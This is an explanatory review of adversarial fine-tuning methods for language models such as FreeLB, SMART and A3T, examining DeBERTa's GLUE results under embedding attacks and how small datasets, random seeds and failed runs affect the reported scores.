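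FreeLB also accounts for dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. It keeps the same parts switched off throughout an update so that each step attacks the same network. In tests by Zhu and colleagues with RoBERTa-large and three steps, keeping them fixed raised median clean accuracy over five runs on RTE from 87.1% to 88.1%, and the Matthews correlation on CoLA from 0.693 to 0.711. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.6% on RTE and 0.676 on CoLA.

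They also measured how much an embedding attack could raise the loss on examples that all their models got right. On RTE, the median rise was 0.00030 for FreeLB, 0.00047 for PGD and 0.00051 for ordinary fine-tuning. This supports the claim that FreeLB makes the loss flatter near an example, but the rises are far too small to show that it prevents wrong answers. The test also used radii small enough that one of the adversarially trained models withstood the attack on every example.

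### Penalising a change in the prediction

Virtual adversarial training leaves the true label out of the attack. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, looked for the perturbation that changes the model's prediction the most, whatever that prediction is. They measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*:

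$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The weight update minimises the ordinary loss on the clean example plus a multiple of this divergence. The model's own prediction serves as a "virtual" label, so the penalty also works on unlabelled text.

The attack starts from a small random perturbation rather than from zero. With no perturbation, the model's predictions for the original and perturbed inputs are identical, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction to follow.

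*SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adapts this idea to pretrained language models and makes the penalty symmetric by adding the divergence in both directions. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on the clean embeddings and 0.6 on the perturbed ones, the divergence is 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so the penalty is 0.54 before weighting.

SMART's second component limits how much each weight update changes the model's predictions. It again uses the symmetric divergence, to penalize predictions that move away from those of a running average of earlier weights. This component involves no attack and is meant to stop the model from losing what it learned in pretraining as it fits a small set of labelled examples.

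SMART's attack takes one step within a radius of 0.00001 under the maximum norm. Altinisik and colleagues used a radius of 0.01 on DeBERTa, a thousand times as large. The comparison is not exact because the base models differ, but it suggests that SMART mainly smooths the model's behaviour very close to each training example. There is little reason to expect such training to protect against much larger perturbations.

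The divergence penalty favors consistency even when the model is wrong. If the model labels "I like this funny movie" as negative, the penalty discourages it from labeling nearby inputs differently, which works against the ordinary loss pushing it towards "positive". Altinisik and colleagues identify this as a reason such methods can lose accuracy.

### Attacking the predicted label: A3T

The usual attack has a different problem with examples that the model gets wrong. It raises the loss for the true label, so it pushes a misclassified example further into the wrong region. Accuracy-aware adversarial training (A3T), which Altinisik and colleagues introduced in 2022, attacks the model's predicted label ŷ and then trains on the true label *y*:

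$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\; \ell\big(f_\theta(E(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

When the model is right, ŷ and *y* are the same and A3T is identical to ordinary PGD training.

For example, a simple two-input classifier might predict +1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is greater than 1 and −1 otherwise. It misclassifies the point (0.4, 0.5), whose true label is +1, because the inputs sum to 0.9. The radius is 0.1 under the maximum norm. The usual attack lowers both inputs, while A3T raises both. The last column gives the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−*y* · score)), where the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1.

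| | Point | Score | Loss for the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.1 | 0.74 |
| Usual attack | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.3 | 0.85 |
| A3T | (0.5, 0.6) | +0.1 | 0.64 |

The usual attack triples a misclassified example's distance from the boundary. A3T moves the example towards the boundary and, with this radius, just across it to the correct side. For linear classifiers with two labels, Altinisik and colleagues prove that A3T's version of a misclassified example is never further from the boundary than the usual attack's version.

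A3T's perturbation therefore makes these examples easier for the model, and the method no longer minimises the worst-case loss. This matters less than it might seem, because an example the model already gets wrong usually counts as wrong under attack too. The perturbation can also make examples too easy, in which case the model learns little from them. Altinisik and colleagues found that a moderate reduction in loss worked best.

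The argument is weaker with three labels. If an MNLI pair is an entailment but the model answers "neutral", attacking "neutral" lowers its probability but may raise that of "contradiction" rather than "entailment", so A3T may replace one wrong answer with another.

On GLUE, A3T had higher average accuracy than ordinary PGD training on both clean and attacked examples. Its treatment of misclassified examples may not explain the whole difference, because the two methods treat correctly classified examples the same way, and a model that has already been through ordinary fine-tuning should classify most training examples correctly.

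Targeted adversarial training also changes the label used in the attack. In *Targeted Adversarial Training for Natural Language Understanding*, Pereira, Liu and colleagues (2021) noticed that BERT wrongly labels MNLI examples "neutral" more often than it mislabels neutral ones. Their method picks a wrong label for each example, favouring those the model most often confuses with the right one, and pushes the embeddings towards it. This concentrates training on common mistakes, whereas A3T tries to make existing mistakes easier to correct.

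### Why clean accuracy may fall

Robust classification is harder than ordinary classification because the model must give the right label throughout a small region around each example, not just at the example itself. A straight line may separate two groups of points but cut through the regions around them, in which case the boundary has to curve. Mądry and colleagues found that small image networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, even though ordinary training had produced accurate classifiers. A larger network did learn from PGD training on the image dataset CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training.

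The two-input classifier shows where the extra difficulty falls. For a linear model with weights *w* and bias *b*, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out the loss under the strongest attack exactly:

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\Big)$$

Here ‖*w*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example above, ε‖*w*‖₁ is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the score fell from −0.1 to −0.3. For a confidently correct example, the score would fall from 5 to 4.8, and the loss would rise by only about 0.0015. The attack therefore adds most to the loss on examples that the model already classifies wrongly or with little confidence. If the model has not yet learned the task, adversarial training makes learning harder.

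A flexible model can memorise the hardest examples during adversarial training. Altinisik and colleagues argue that pushing misclassified examples further into the wrong region forces the decision boundary into complicated shapes that fit the training data but not new data. In 50 runs on artificial data with 16 training examples per class, A3T averaged 83.6% accuracy, 1.2 points more than training with the usual attack. On CIFAR-10, they report 89.0% for A3T and 87.3% for PGD training, but the PGD figure is the same as in Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper. If they copied it, differences in the training set-up could explain part of the gap.

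The attack also changes the distribution of the training data, so a model trained only on attacked embeddings learns from different vectors than ordinary text produces. The mismatch grows with the size of the perturbation. Zhu, Liu and colleagues varied the attack's step size on SST-2 with BERT-base in *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance*. As the step size increased, clean accuracy fell and accuracy under attack rose, until training failed to converge. At a step size of 0.04, clean accuracy was 89.1% with PGD and 92.2% with FreeLB, compared with 92.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

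### Why clean accuracy may rise

Adversarial training can also regularise a model, meaning it discourages the model from fitting accidental details of its training data. A model that changes its answer when an embedding moves slightly has probably learned such details. Penalising those changes favours simpler patterns that are more likely to hold for new sentences.

The gains on GLUE are well established for BERT and RoBERTa. Pereira and colleagues compared several methods on BERT-base by their average development-set score, which combines accuracy with the other GLUE metrics. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.5, FreeLB 83.5, virtual adversarial training 83.7 and targeted training 84.2. Even PGD, which lowered BERT's clean accuracy on SST-2, raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI from 90.2% to 90.5% in Zhu and colleagues' FreeLB experiments. The two PGD results come from different backbones,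 but the perturbations also differ, and a gentle attack regularises the model without changing the training data much.

It is harder to say how much of the gain needs an attack at all. Jiang and colleagues removed SMART's two components in turn, again using BERT-base:

| | MNLI | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 84.5 | 63.5 |
| SMART | 85.6 | 71.2 |
| SMART without the attack | 84.8 | 70.8 |
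| SMART without the limit on updates | 85.4 | 71.2 |

On MNLI, most of the gain disappears without the attack. On RTE, limiting updates alone produces nearly all of the gain, so a higher RTE score does not show that attacked examples are necessary. The remaining 0.4-point difference corresponds to one development example.

Random noise is a useful control because it perturbs the embeddings in a random direction rather than the most damaging one. In their 2016 experiments on film reviews, Miyato and colleagues found that every adversarial method beat every version with random noise. This is good evidence that the direction of the perturbation matters, though they used an older type of network than DeBERTa.

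The evidence for pretrained models is more mixed. In *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that PGD training raised BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 85.2%, but lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, from 39.4% to 36.0%. On MNLI and SST-2, the attack substantially changed the encoder's output vectors. On HellaSwag, it changed them no more than random noise did, although it raised the loss. Wu and colleagues conclude that on HellaSwag the attack fooled the final classification layer and taught the encoder little. Their alternative, CreAT, also rewards the attack for changing the encoder's output, and it raised HellaSwag accuracy to 40.5%. This supports their explanation but does not prove it, since they compared only four tasks, which differ in many other ways.

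### Separating the clean and adversarial losses

If adversarial training can both raise and lower clean accuracy, controlling the balance between these effects would be useful. Mixing a clean loss with an attacked loss gives only rough control, because the attacked loss already contains the clean one. Zhu and colleagues show this with a first-order approximation in their paper on adaptive training.

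Suppose each step of the attack is δₜ = α*g*ₜ, where *g*ₜ is the current gradient, and ignore the projection. To first order, the step raises the loss by *g*ₜ · δₜ, which equals ‖δₜ‖²/α. Adding up *k* steps gives

$$\ell(x+\delta_1+\dots+\delta_k) \;\approx\; \ell(x) + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\|\delta_t\|^2$$

The first term is the clean loss, and the sum is the extra loss from the attack. With three PGD steps, each squared term has a weight of 1, for a total of 3. FreeLB instead averages the loss over the points reached after each step. All three points include the first step, two include the second and one includes the third, so the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, for a total of 2. This would explain why FreeLB preserves more clean accuracy than PGD but is less robust. In the original FreeLB algorithm, the average starts one step earlier, at the initial perturbation, which lowers the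 total to 1.

The adaptive method gives each step its own weight *w*ₜ and multiplies the whole perturbation by a factor β. It then trains on

$$\ell\Big(x+\beta\sum_{t=1}^{k} w_t\,\delta_t\Big)$$

Training adjusts the step weights to raise this loss and the model's weights to lower it. For PGD, β equals the number of steps *k*, so equal step weights of 1/*k* reproduce the ordinary PGD perturbation.

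The method trains on one perturbed input and does not compute the clean loss separately, so the two parts of the loss in the derivation are separate only as far as the approximation holds. Zhu and colleagues show that the approximate and actual losses stay close when BERT is trained on SST-2, but the approximation should get worse as perturbations grow, which is also when clean accuracy suffers most. They also require the step weights to sum to 1 but say that each one starts at 1. If training does not rescale the weights, the perturbation is several times larger than PGD's, and part of the method's effect could come from the larger perturbation rather than from the learned weights.

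In a test with DeBERTa-v3-base on SST-2, clean accuracy was 96.0% after ordinary fine-tuning, 95.2% with PGD and 95.8% with the adaptive method, which also did better under attack. The adaptive method's advantage over PGD on clean text is five of the 872 development examples. This difference is consistent with a better balance between clean accuracy and robustness, but too small to establish one.

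### The cost of training

Each attack step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The steps can't run in parallel, since each depends on the one before. The table shows the number of forward-backward pairs for each weight update that uses *K* attack steps.

| Method | Pairs of passes per update | With three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | – |
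| One-step sign method | 2 | – |
| PGD | *K* + 1 | 4 |
| FreeLB | *K* | 3 |
| A3T | *K* + 1, plus a forward pass to get the predicted label | 4, plus a forward pass |
| Adaptive version of PGD or FreeLB | *K* + 1 | 4 |

Virtual adversarial training normally uses one attack step. Miyato and colleagues estimated that it requires at most three times as much computation as ordinary training, and Pereira and colleagues found that it took roughly twice as long in practice. SMART also needs a forward pass through a copy of the model that uses an average of earlier weights.

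Measured times broadly match these counts. With five attack steps on BERT-base, one epoch of SST-2 training took Zhu and colleagues 902 seconds with PGD and 781 with FreeLB. The adaptive version added 10 seconds to PGD and 139 to FreeLB. The FreeLB increase is 18%, close to the 20% or so expected from adding one pair of passes to its five. The extra computation is needed only during training, and the finished model still classifies a sentence in a single forward pass.

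## What does adversarial fine-tuning do to DeBERTa on each GLUE task?

In Altinisik and colleagues' test of A3T on seven GLUE tasks, adversarial fine-tuning raised DeBERTa-base's average accuracy under an embedding attack from 21.2% to about 50%. Clean accuracy held up on most tasks but fell sharply on MRPC and CoLA. Even after this gain, average accuracy under attack was below the 53% or so that a classifier would get by always giving the most common label.

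### The A3T experiment

Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task. They first used ordinary fine-tuning for three epochs (passes through the training data). They then froze the first five of DeBERTa-base's 12 layers and trained for three more epochs with ordinary fine-tuning, PGD training or A3T. All three models trained for the same number of epochs, so extra epochs can't explain the differences between them.

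The five lower layers are frozen in the second stage, so their weights are the same in all three models. An attack on the embeddings passes through these layers first, and only the upper seven layers and the classification layer can learn to resist its effects. If the frozen layers greatly amplify a small perturbation, adversarial training in this set-up can't correct that.

Both kinds of adversarial training used three steps of PGD with a radius of 0.01, starting from small random noise. The test used the same attack, always using the true label.

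The table gives the main results. The six-task averages cover SST-2, MRPC, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE, which are all scored by accuracy. CoLA's Matthews correlation is multiplied by 100.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD training | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, average of six tasks | 87.4 | 84.4 | 88.4 |
| Clean, CoLA | 61.7 | 37.0 | about 38 |
| Clean, average of all seven | 83.7 | 77.6 | 81.2 |
| Under embedding attack, average of six tasks | 21.2 | 49.1 | 51.9 |

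Altinisik and colleagues report that A3T's clean average over seven tasks is 2.5 points below that of ordinary fine-tuning and 3.6 points above that of PGD training. The seven-task averages and A3T's CoLA score are calculated from these differences and the other figures.

These figures come from the 2022 preprint. Altinisik and colleagues published the work in the journal *Machine Learning* in September 2023, and the GLUE results seem unchanged. The differences in the journal version match the preprint's averages. For example, A3T leads PGD training by 2.8 points under attack in both.

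The attack removes about three quarters of the model's correct answers after ordinary fine-tuning, but about two fifths after either kind of adversarial training. The model keeps 58% of its clean average under attack after PGD training and 59% after A3T, so A3T's higher accuracy under attack mostly reflects its higher clean accuracy.

In the A3T paper's results, including CoLA shrinks A3T's average lead over PGD training under attack from 2.8 points to 1.5. A3T must therefore have scored about 6 points lower than PGD training on attacked CoLA sentences.

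### Where clean accuracy falls

PGD training lowers the six-task clean average by 3.0 points, but the loss is concentrated in a single task:

| Clean score | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 88.7 | 69.8 | −18.9 |
| CoLA | 61.7 | 37.0 | −24.7 |
| Average of SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE | 87.1 | 87.3 | +0.2 |

MRPC's score falls by 18.9 points, which alone lowers the six-task average by 3.15 points, slightly more than the observed drop. The average of the other five tasks therefore does not fall, although gains on some could offset losses on others. This is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result for DeBERTa-v3-base on SST-2, where PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points.

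PGD training lowers the MRPC score by 19 points, leaving the model barely better than a constant answer. Always answering "equivalent" scores about 68%, and the model gets only about seven more of the 408 development examples right. It has lost nearly everything it learned about paraphrases in the first stage. MRPC has only 3,668 training examples, but RTE has even fewer, so size alone may not explain the drop.

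On CoLA, the adversarially fine-tuned model still does better than a constant answer, which would score 0, but its correlation drops by two fifths. With A3T the drop is almost as large. CoLA also explains why Altinisik and colleagues describe A3T as slightly reducing clean performance. A3T gains a point over ordinary fine-tuning on the six accuracy tasks, and only its loss of more than 20 points on CoLA makes the overall average change negative. The drop on CoLA may be so large partly because grammaticality depends on finer details of wording than sentiment or topic does.

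A3T's one-point clean gain is too small to rely on. Altinisik and colleagues report no error bars for GLUE, and a six-point change on one task is enough to move the six-task average by one point. On RTE, six points is 17 of 277 examples. PGD training lowered scores on MRPC and CoLA by much more than they would usually fluctuate between runs, although only repeated runs would show how reliably this happens.

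### Attacked accuracy and constant answers

The individual task scores suggest that the score of 49.1% under attack does not mean the model withstood the attack on about half the examples in each task. The next table compares PGD training's accuracy under attack on the four largest tasks with the majority-class rates given earlier.

| Task | Attacked accuracy after PGD training | Majority-class rate |
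|---|---|---|
| QNLI | 50.5 | about 50 |
| QQP | 63.7 | 63 |
| SST-2 | 50.4 | 51 |
| MNLI | 33.2 | about 33 |

All four scores are within about a point of the accuracy the model would get by always predicting the majority class. This would be a strange coincidence if the model were resisting the attack on some examples and failing on others for unrelated reasons. If attacked accuracy were equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and the clean score of around 90%, the chance of it coming within a point of the majority-class rate would be roughly 1 in 45 for each task.

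QQP is the most informative of the four because random guessing would score 50% on it, while always answering "not duplicate" scores 63%. On SST-2 and QNLI, both strategies would score about 50%, so those scores can't distinguish guessing from a fixed answer.

The likely explanation is that, on these tasks, the model gives nearly every attacked input the same label. This is an inference from the scores that Altinisik and colleagues do not draw; they interpret the higher attacked accuracy as robustness. The majority-class rates are rounded, and those for QNLI and MNLI are only approximate, so the figures can't show whether the model always gives one answer or nearly always does.

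A model can be accurate on clean text and still give a constant answer under attack. For example, suppose a model gives every pair of different questions in QQP a score of 1 and every duplicate pair a score of −1, and the attack can move any score by up to 1.5.

| Answer "not duplicate" if the score is above | Clean accuracy | Different questions under attack | Duplicates under attack | Attacked accuracy |
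|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | fall to −0.5, wrong | rise to 0.5, wrong | 0% |
| −0.9 | 100% | fall to −0.5, right | rise to 0.5, wrong | 63% |

Moving the threshold raises attacked accuracy from 0% to 63% without changing clean accuracy, but the model is just as sensitive to the perturbation. The new threshold protects only one label. No threshold can protect both, because the two groups' scores are only 2 apart and the attack moves each by 1.5. A real network is much more complicated, but adversarial training could reach a similar solution when it can't reduce the perturbation's effect.

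An attacker could almost always get such a model to label duplicate questions as different, but could almost never get it to label different questions as duplicates. Whether this protection is useful depends on which mistake matters, and overall accuracy does not distinguish between the two.

Counting the labels the model assigns under attack would show whether the inference is right. If it is, nearly all the answers on QQP would be "not duplicate". Accuracy for each true label would work equally well, since a model that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one label and 0% on the rest. The Matthews correlation would also work, since it would be close to 0 for such a model.

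The pattern fails on at least one of the smaller tasks, MRPC and RTE. The six-task average implies that the PGD-trained model averaged 48.4% on the two, whereas always giving each task's more common answer would average 60.5%. Always giving the less common answer on one or both tasks would not produce 48.4% either. The attack therefore still seems to cause mistakes in both directions on at least one of them.

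A3T's accuracy under attack is clearly above the majority-class rate, the score for always predicting the most common label, on QNLI, QQP and MNLI. To exceed that rate, a model must withstand the attack on at least some examples of more than one label. These results are therefore the best evidence in the experiment that adversarial fine-tuning can make DeBERTa's use of the input more robust.

Even so, A3T averages 51.9% over the six tasks, below the 53% from always giving the most common answer. A3T beats that baseline on QNLI, QQP and MNLI, so its average on SST-2, MRPC and RTE must be below the baseline. That average is less than 55.2%, compared with 57.3% for the baseline. A3T's lead over PGD training is not large either. If A3T did at least as well as PGD training on SST-2, MRPC and RTE, its lead on the other three tasks would average at most 5.6 points.

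Ordinary fine-tuning scores 21.2%, even further below the constant-answer level, but this low score shows that the model still responds to its input, since the attack can push examples of every label across the decision boundary. The rise from 21.2% to 49.1% is therefore a real change in behaviour, though on the largest tasks it may mostly mean that the model now errs toward a single label instead of misclassifying examples of every label.

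### How demanding was the attack?

Altinisik and colleagues describe attacking the embeddings as a worst-case test because the attacker can alter the model's internal vectors directly. The access is worst-case, but three steps of PGD may not find the worst perturbation within the radius. They do not state the step size for GLUE. If it were 0.001, for instance, three steps could move each number by only 0.003, less than a third of the permitted change. An attack with more steps and several random starts could find perturbations that this one missed.

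Using the same attack in training and testing makes the problem worse. A model can learn to resist that attack by producing misleading gradients near the training examples, which steer the attack's search away from damaging perturbations that still exist nearby. A different attack can reveal this. Altinisik and colleagues also tested their image classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard combination of stronger attacks. Bilateral adversarial training, an earlier defence in that comparison, had the highest clean accuracy but very little robustness against AutoAttack. They report no comparable test on GLUE.

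A stronger attack could also change the ranking. If PGD training produces a fixed answer on attacked QNLI and QQP examples, a stronger search within the same radius might not lower the score any further. A3T's answers still depend on the input, so its score could drop more, and its lead under three steps of PGD might shrink or disappear under thirty.

The results also cover only one radius, 0.01. With a radius close to zero, even the ordinary model would keep nearly all its clean accuracy, and with a very large one, no model could retain any information about the sentence. Even if PGD training gives a constant answer at 0.01, it might still offer useful protection at 0.002, where the attack is less able to move examples across the decision boundary. Testing several radii would show where each model begins to fail.

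The number of epochs could also affect the scores. Altinisik and colleagues found that A3T suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new examples falls as adversarial training continues, while clean accuracy hardly changes. They used three adversarial epochs on every GLUE task. That is about 468 batches of 16 examples on RTE and more than 73,000 on MNLI, so three epochs is unlikely to be the best stopping point for both.

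### Accuracy as the perturbation grows

A 2025 study did measure accuracy over a range of perturbation sizes, though with random noise instead of an attack and without DeBERTa. Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, fine-tuned BERT, Llama 2 and several sizes of OPT, a family of text-generating models, on GLUE. The test adds normally distributed noise to every number in the embeddings:

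$$e' = e + \delta v, \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The number δ sets the strength of the noise. As δ increases, accuracy averaged over the GLUE development sets falls for every model, but more slowly after training with JacHess than after ordinary fine-tuning.

JacHess is a regularisation method that Jukić and Šnajder (2024) introduced in *From Robustness to Improved Generalization and Calibration in Pre-trained Language Models*. It makes the network less sensitive to its embeddings without running any attack. The Jacobian of a layer is the matrix of first derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to the embeddings, so it describes how far the outputs move when the embeddings change slightly. The Hessian contains the second derivatives, which describe how quickly that sensitivity itself changes. JacHess penalises the size of both at every layer *k*:

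$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k \Big( \|J^{(k)}\|_F + \sum_{d \in D^{(k)}} \|H^{(k)}_d\|_F \Big)$$

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and λₖ sets the strength of the penalty at each layer. Each output of a layer has its own Hessian, so JacHess uses a small random sample *D* of outputs, ten by default.

Computing these matrices in full would be far too expensive. The method instead multiplies the Jacobian by a random vector *v*, which takes one backward pass, and uses the identity

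$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[v^\top J J^\top v] = \operatorname{Tr}(JJ^\top) = \|J\|_F^2$$

The squared length of the product is therefore, on average, the squared norm that the method needs. The same trick works for the Hessian.

Cross-Hölder regularisation, like JacHess, penalises first and second derivatives, but only those of the final scores. Jukić and Šnajder found that it did not significantly improve on ordinary fine-tuning when random noise was added to the embeddings, and they suggest that JacHess does better because it acts on every layer. Cross-Hölder still raised BERT's average clean score from 75.2 to 76.2, so a method can improve clean accuracy without significantly improving resistance even to random noise.

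Noise is a much milder test than PGD because random changes mostly cancel out. A model's performance could easily stay flat as noise grows and still collapse against an attacker who chooses the direction of the change. The averages over tasks also hide whether the models start giving the same answer to every input as the noise grows, because each task has a different majority-class rate.

The clean scores are more directly relevant to DeBERTa's losses on MRPC and CoLA. Jukić reports the average of five runs for each task. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the version of JacHess that applies the penalty to 1,000 additional unlabelled examples. MRPC and QQP use F1, and all scores are multiplied by 100.

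| Task | BERT, ordinary | BERT, JacHess | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, JacHess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 46.6 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| SST-2 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| MRPC | 85.2 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 95.1 |
| QQP | 81.0 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 92.9 |
| MNLI | 70.0 | 72.3 | 84.3 | 87.2 |
| QNLI | 83.2 | 85.4 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
| RTE | 61.0 | 64.3 | 78.1 | 81.3 |

Every score rises, and CoLA gains the most in both models, so reducing sensitivity to the embeddings does not have to damage CoLA or MRPC. The losses in the DeBERTa experiment more likely come from how PGD training reduces that sensitivity, with strong perturbations and no clean examples in the second stage, or from something particular to DeBERTa and that set-up.

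Part of JacHess's gain comes from the extra text. When the penalty used only the training examples, BERT scored 51.4 on CoLA instead of 55.7, and 84.8 on MRPC, slightly below its score with ordinary fine-tuning. Jukić also limited the larger training sets to 10,000 examples, which lowers the starting scores on tasks such as MNLI and leaves more room for regularisation to improve them.

Too much smoothing removes almost all of the benefit. When Jukić raised the number of outputs in the Hessian penalty from 10 to 50, BERT's average score over all eight tasks, including STS-B, fell from 78.3 to 75.4, close to the 75.2 of ordinary fine-tuning.

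## Why are small datasets such as RTE and MRPC different?

RTE and MRPC have so few training examples that fine-tuning on them lasts only a few hundred updates and sometimes fails outright. Their development sets are small too, which makes even a successful run's score imprecise. Both problems affect how to read these results for DeBERTa-base from Altinisik and colleagues:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | PGD training | A3T |
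|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, clean | 88.7 | 69.8 | 88.9 |
| MRPC, under embedding attack | 12.0 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| RTE, clean | 73.3 | 71.9 | 77.2 |
| RTE, under embedding attack | 1.2 | 31.2 | 29.7 |

Clean accuracy on MRPC collapsed after PGD training but not after A3T. The drop is far too large to come from the choice of development examples, though it may come from one bad training run. On RTE, A3T's 3.9-point gain in clean accuracy is small enough that it could be due to chance.

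### How precise is a score on 277 examples?

After ordinary fine-tuning, DeBERTa got 203 of RTE's 277 development examples right. Another 277 examples of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of that difference. For an accuracy *p* measured on *n* examples, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.733 \times 0.267}{277}} \approx 0.027$$

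or 2.7 percentage points. A score usually falls within two standard errors of the model's true accuracy, so 73.3% is compatible with anything from about 68% to 79%. The standard error for the same training method is 1.6 points on MRPC, 0.35 on MNLI and 0.14 on QQP.

A comparison between two models can be more precise because both classify the same examples, and only those that exactly one model gets right affect the difference. If A3T corrects *b* of the ordinary model's errors and makes *c* new ones, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. A3T's gain of 3.9 points on RTE is a net 11 examples. If it corrected 11 errors and made no new ones, the standard error would be 1.2 points, and the gain would be more than three times as large. If it corrected 30 and made 19 new ones, the standard error would be 2.5 points, and the gain would be unremarkable. Altinisik and colleagues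 report only the totals, which are consistent with both cases.

Small test sets also make real improvements hard to detect. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that several GLUE tasks have too few test examples to give most comparisons with the best models enough statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect that exists. A true difference between two models has to be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of being detected. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the examples, that is 5.3 points on RTE but only 0.9 on MNLI.

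The MRPC drop easily passes a significance test. It is 77 of 408 examples, and even if the two models' errors were unrelated, the standard error of the difference would be only 2.8 points. The gaps between PGD training and A3T under attack are too small to pass as easily, at about four examples on RTE and nine on MRPC.

### Random seeds and failed runs

The standard error covers only the choice of test examples. Training is also random, because the seed sets the starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training examples. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) fine-tuned BERT-large with 25 seeds on each of three small GLUE tasks. It compared the usual three-epoch recipe with a longer one that also corrects a flaw in the optimiser. The table gives the mean score, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets, and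 the best run.

| | Usual recipe | Best run | Revised recipe | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.5 | 67.3 (2.7) | 71.1 |
| MRPC (F1) | 84.0 (3.9) | 91.2 | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.7 |
| CoLA (Matthews correlation × 100) | 45.6 (25.6) | 64.6 | 62.1 (1.8) | 65.3 |

With the usual recipe, the average RTE run did worse than always predicting the most common label, which scores 53%. Mosbach and colleagues call a run failed if its final accuracy is no higher than this majority-class rate. In the failed RTE runs, the training loss stayed near 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of 50%. The gradients had almost vanished in the lower layers, so training mostly changed the top of the network.

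The flaw is in how BERT's original code used Adam, the standard optimiser. Adam sizes each update using running averages of the gradient and of its square. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first, and Adam normally corrects for this. BERT's version left the correction out, which multiplies update number *t* by

$$\frac{1-0.9^{t}}{\sqrt{1-0.999^{t}}}$$

Without Adam's bias correction, updates are 6.5 times too large at the tenth step and 3.2 times too large at the hundredth. They are still 1.6 times too large at the end of three epochs on RTE. Training on MNLI takes far more steps, so nearly all of its updates are the right size. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE with 50 seeds in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*. Without the correction, 48% of the runs scored below 55%.

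The small number of updates matters more for these failures than the small number of examples. Mosbach and colleagues cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 training examples each, and many more runs failed when they trained for three epochs. When they trained for as many updates as on the full dataset, no run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one of 25 failed on CoLA. Accuracy was still lower than with all the data.

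Even successful runs with the same training loss can differ noticeably in development accuracy, and accuracy on RTE still has a standard deviation of 2.7 points with the revised recipe. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.7, or 3.8 points. If DeBERTa-base varied as much as BERT-large, two runs of the same method would often differ by as much as A3T and ordinary fine-tuning did.

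Scores on larger datasets vary much less between random seeds. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 4.3 points on the SuperGLUE version of RTE, 0.4 on QNLI and 0.3 on QQP. Averaging over tasks only partly removes this variation. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), changing the fine-tuning seed moved a seven-task average by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while the methods being compared differed by at most 0.3.

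A failed run can also make a new method look far better than it is. *HyPe* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) adds random noise to the vectors between a model's layers during fine-tuning. With ELECTRA-large on CoLA, the average of three runs was 46.4 with ordinary fine-tuning and 68.9 with HyPe. The ordinary runs had a standard deviation of 32.8, which is what one run at 0 and two at about 69.6 would produce. If those were the scores, ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than HyPe in the two runs that worked, and HyPe's whole gain came from avoiding one failure.

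### Was the MRPC collapse a failed run?

PGD training on MRPC looks like a failed run, although its accuracy of 69.8% narrowly misses the definition because it is just above the majority-class rate of 68%. The PGD-trained model lost only 4.2 points under attack, as a nearly constant classifier would, while A3T lost 25.4. The PGD-trained model's slightly higher attacked accuracy is therefore probably due to the collapse rather than better protection.

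The PGD-trained model did not collapse this way on RTE, where it kept a clean accuracy of 71.9%. Its accuracy under attack was 31.2%, which is lower than it would get by always predicting either label, so the model still responds to its input and the attack causes mistakes on both labels.

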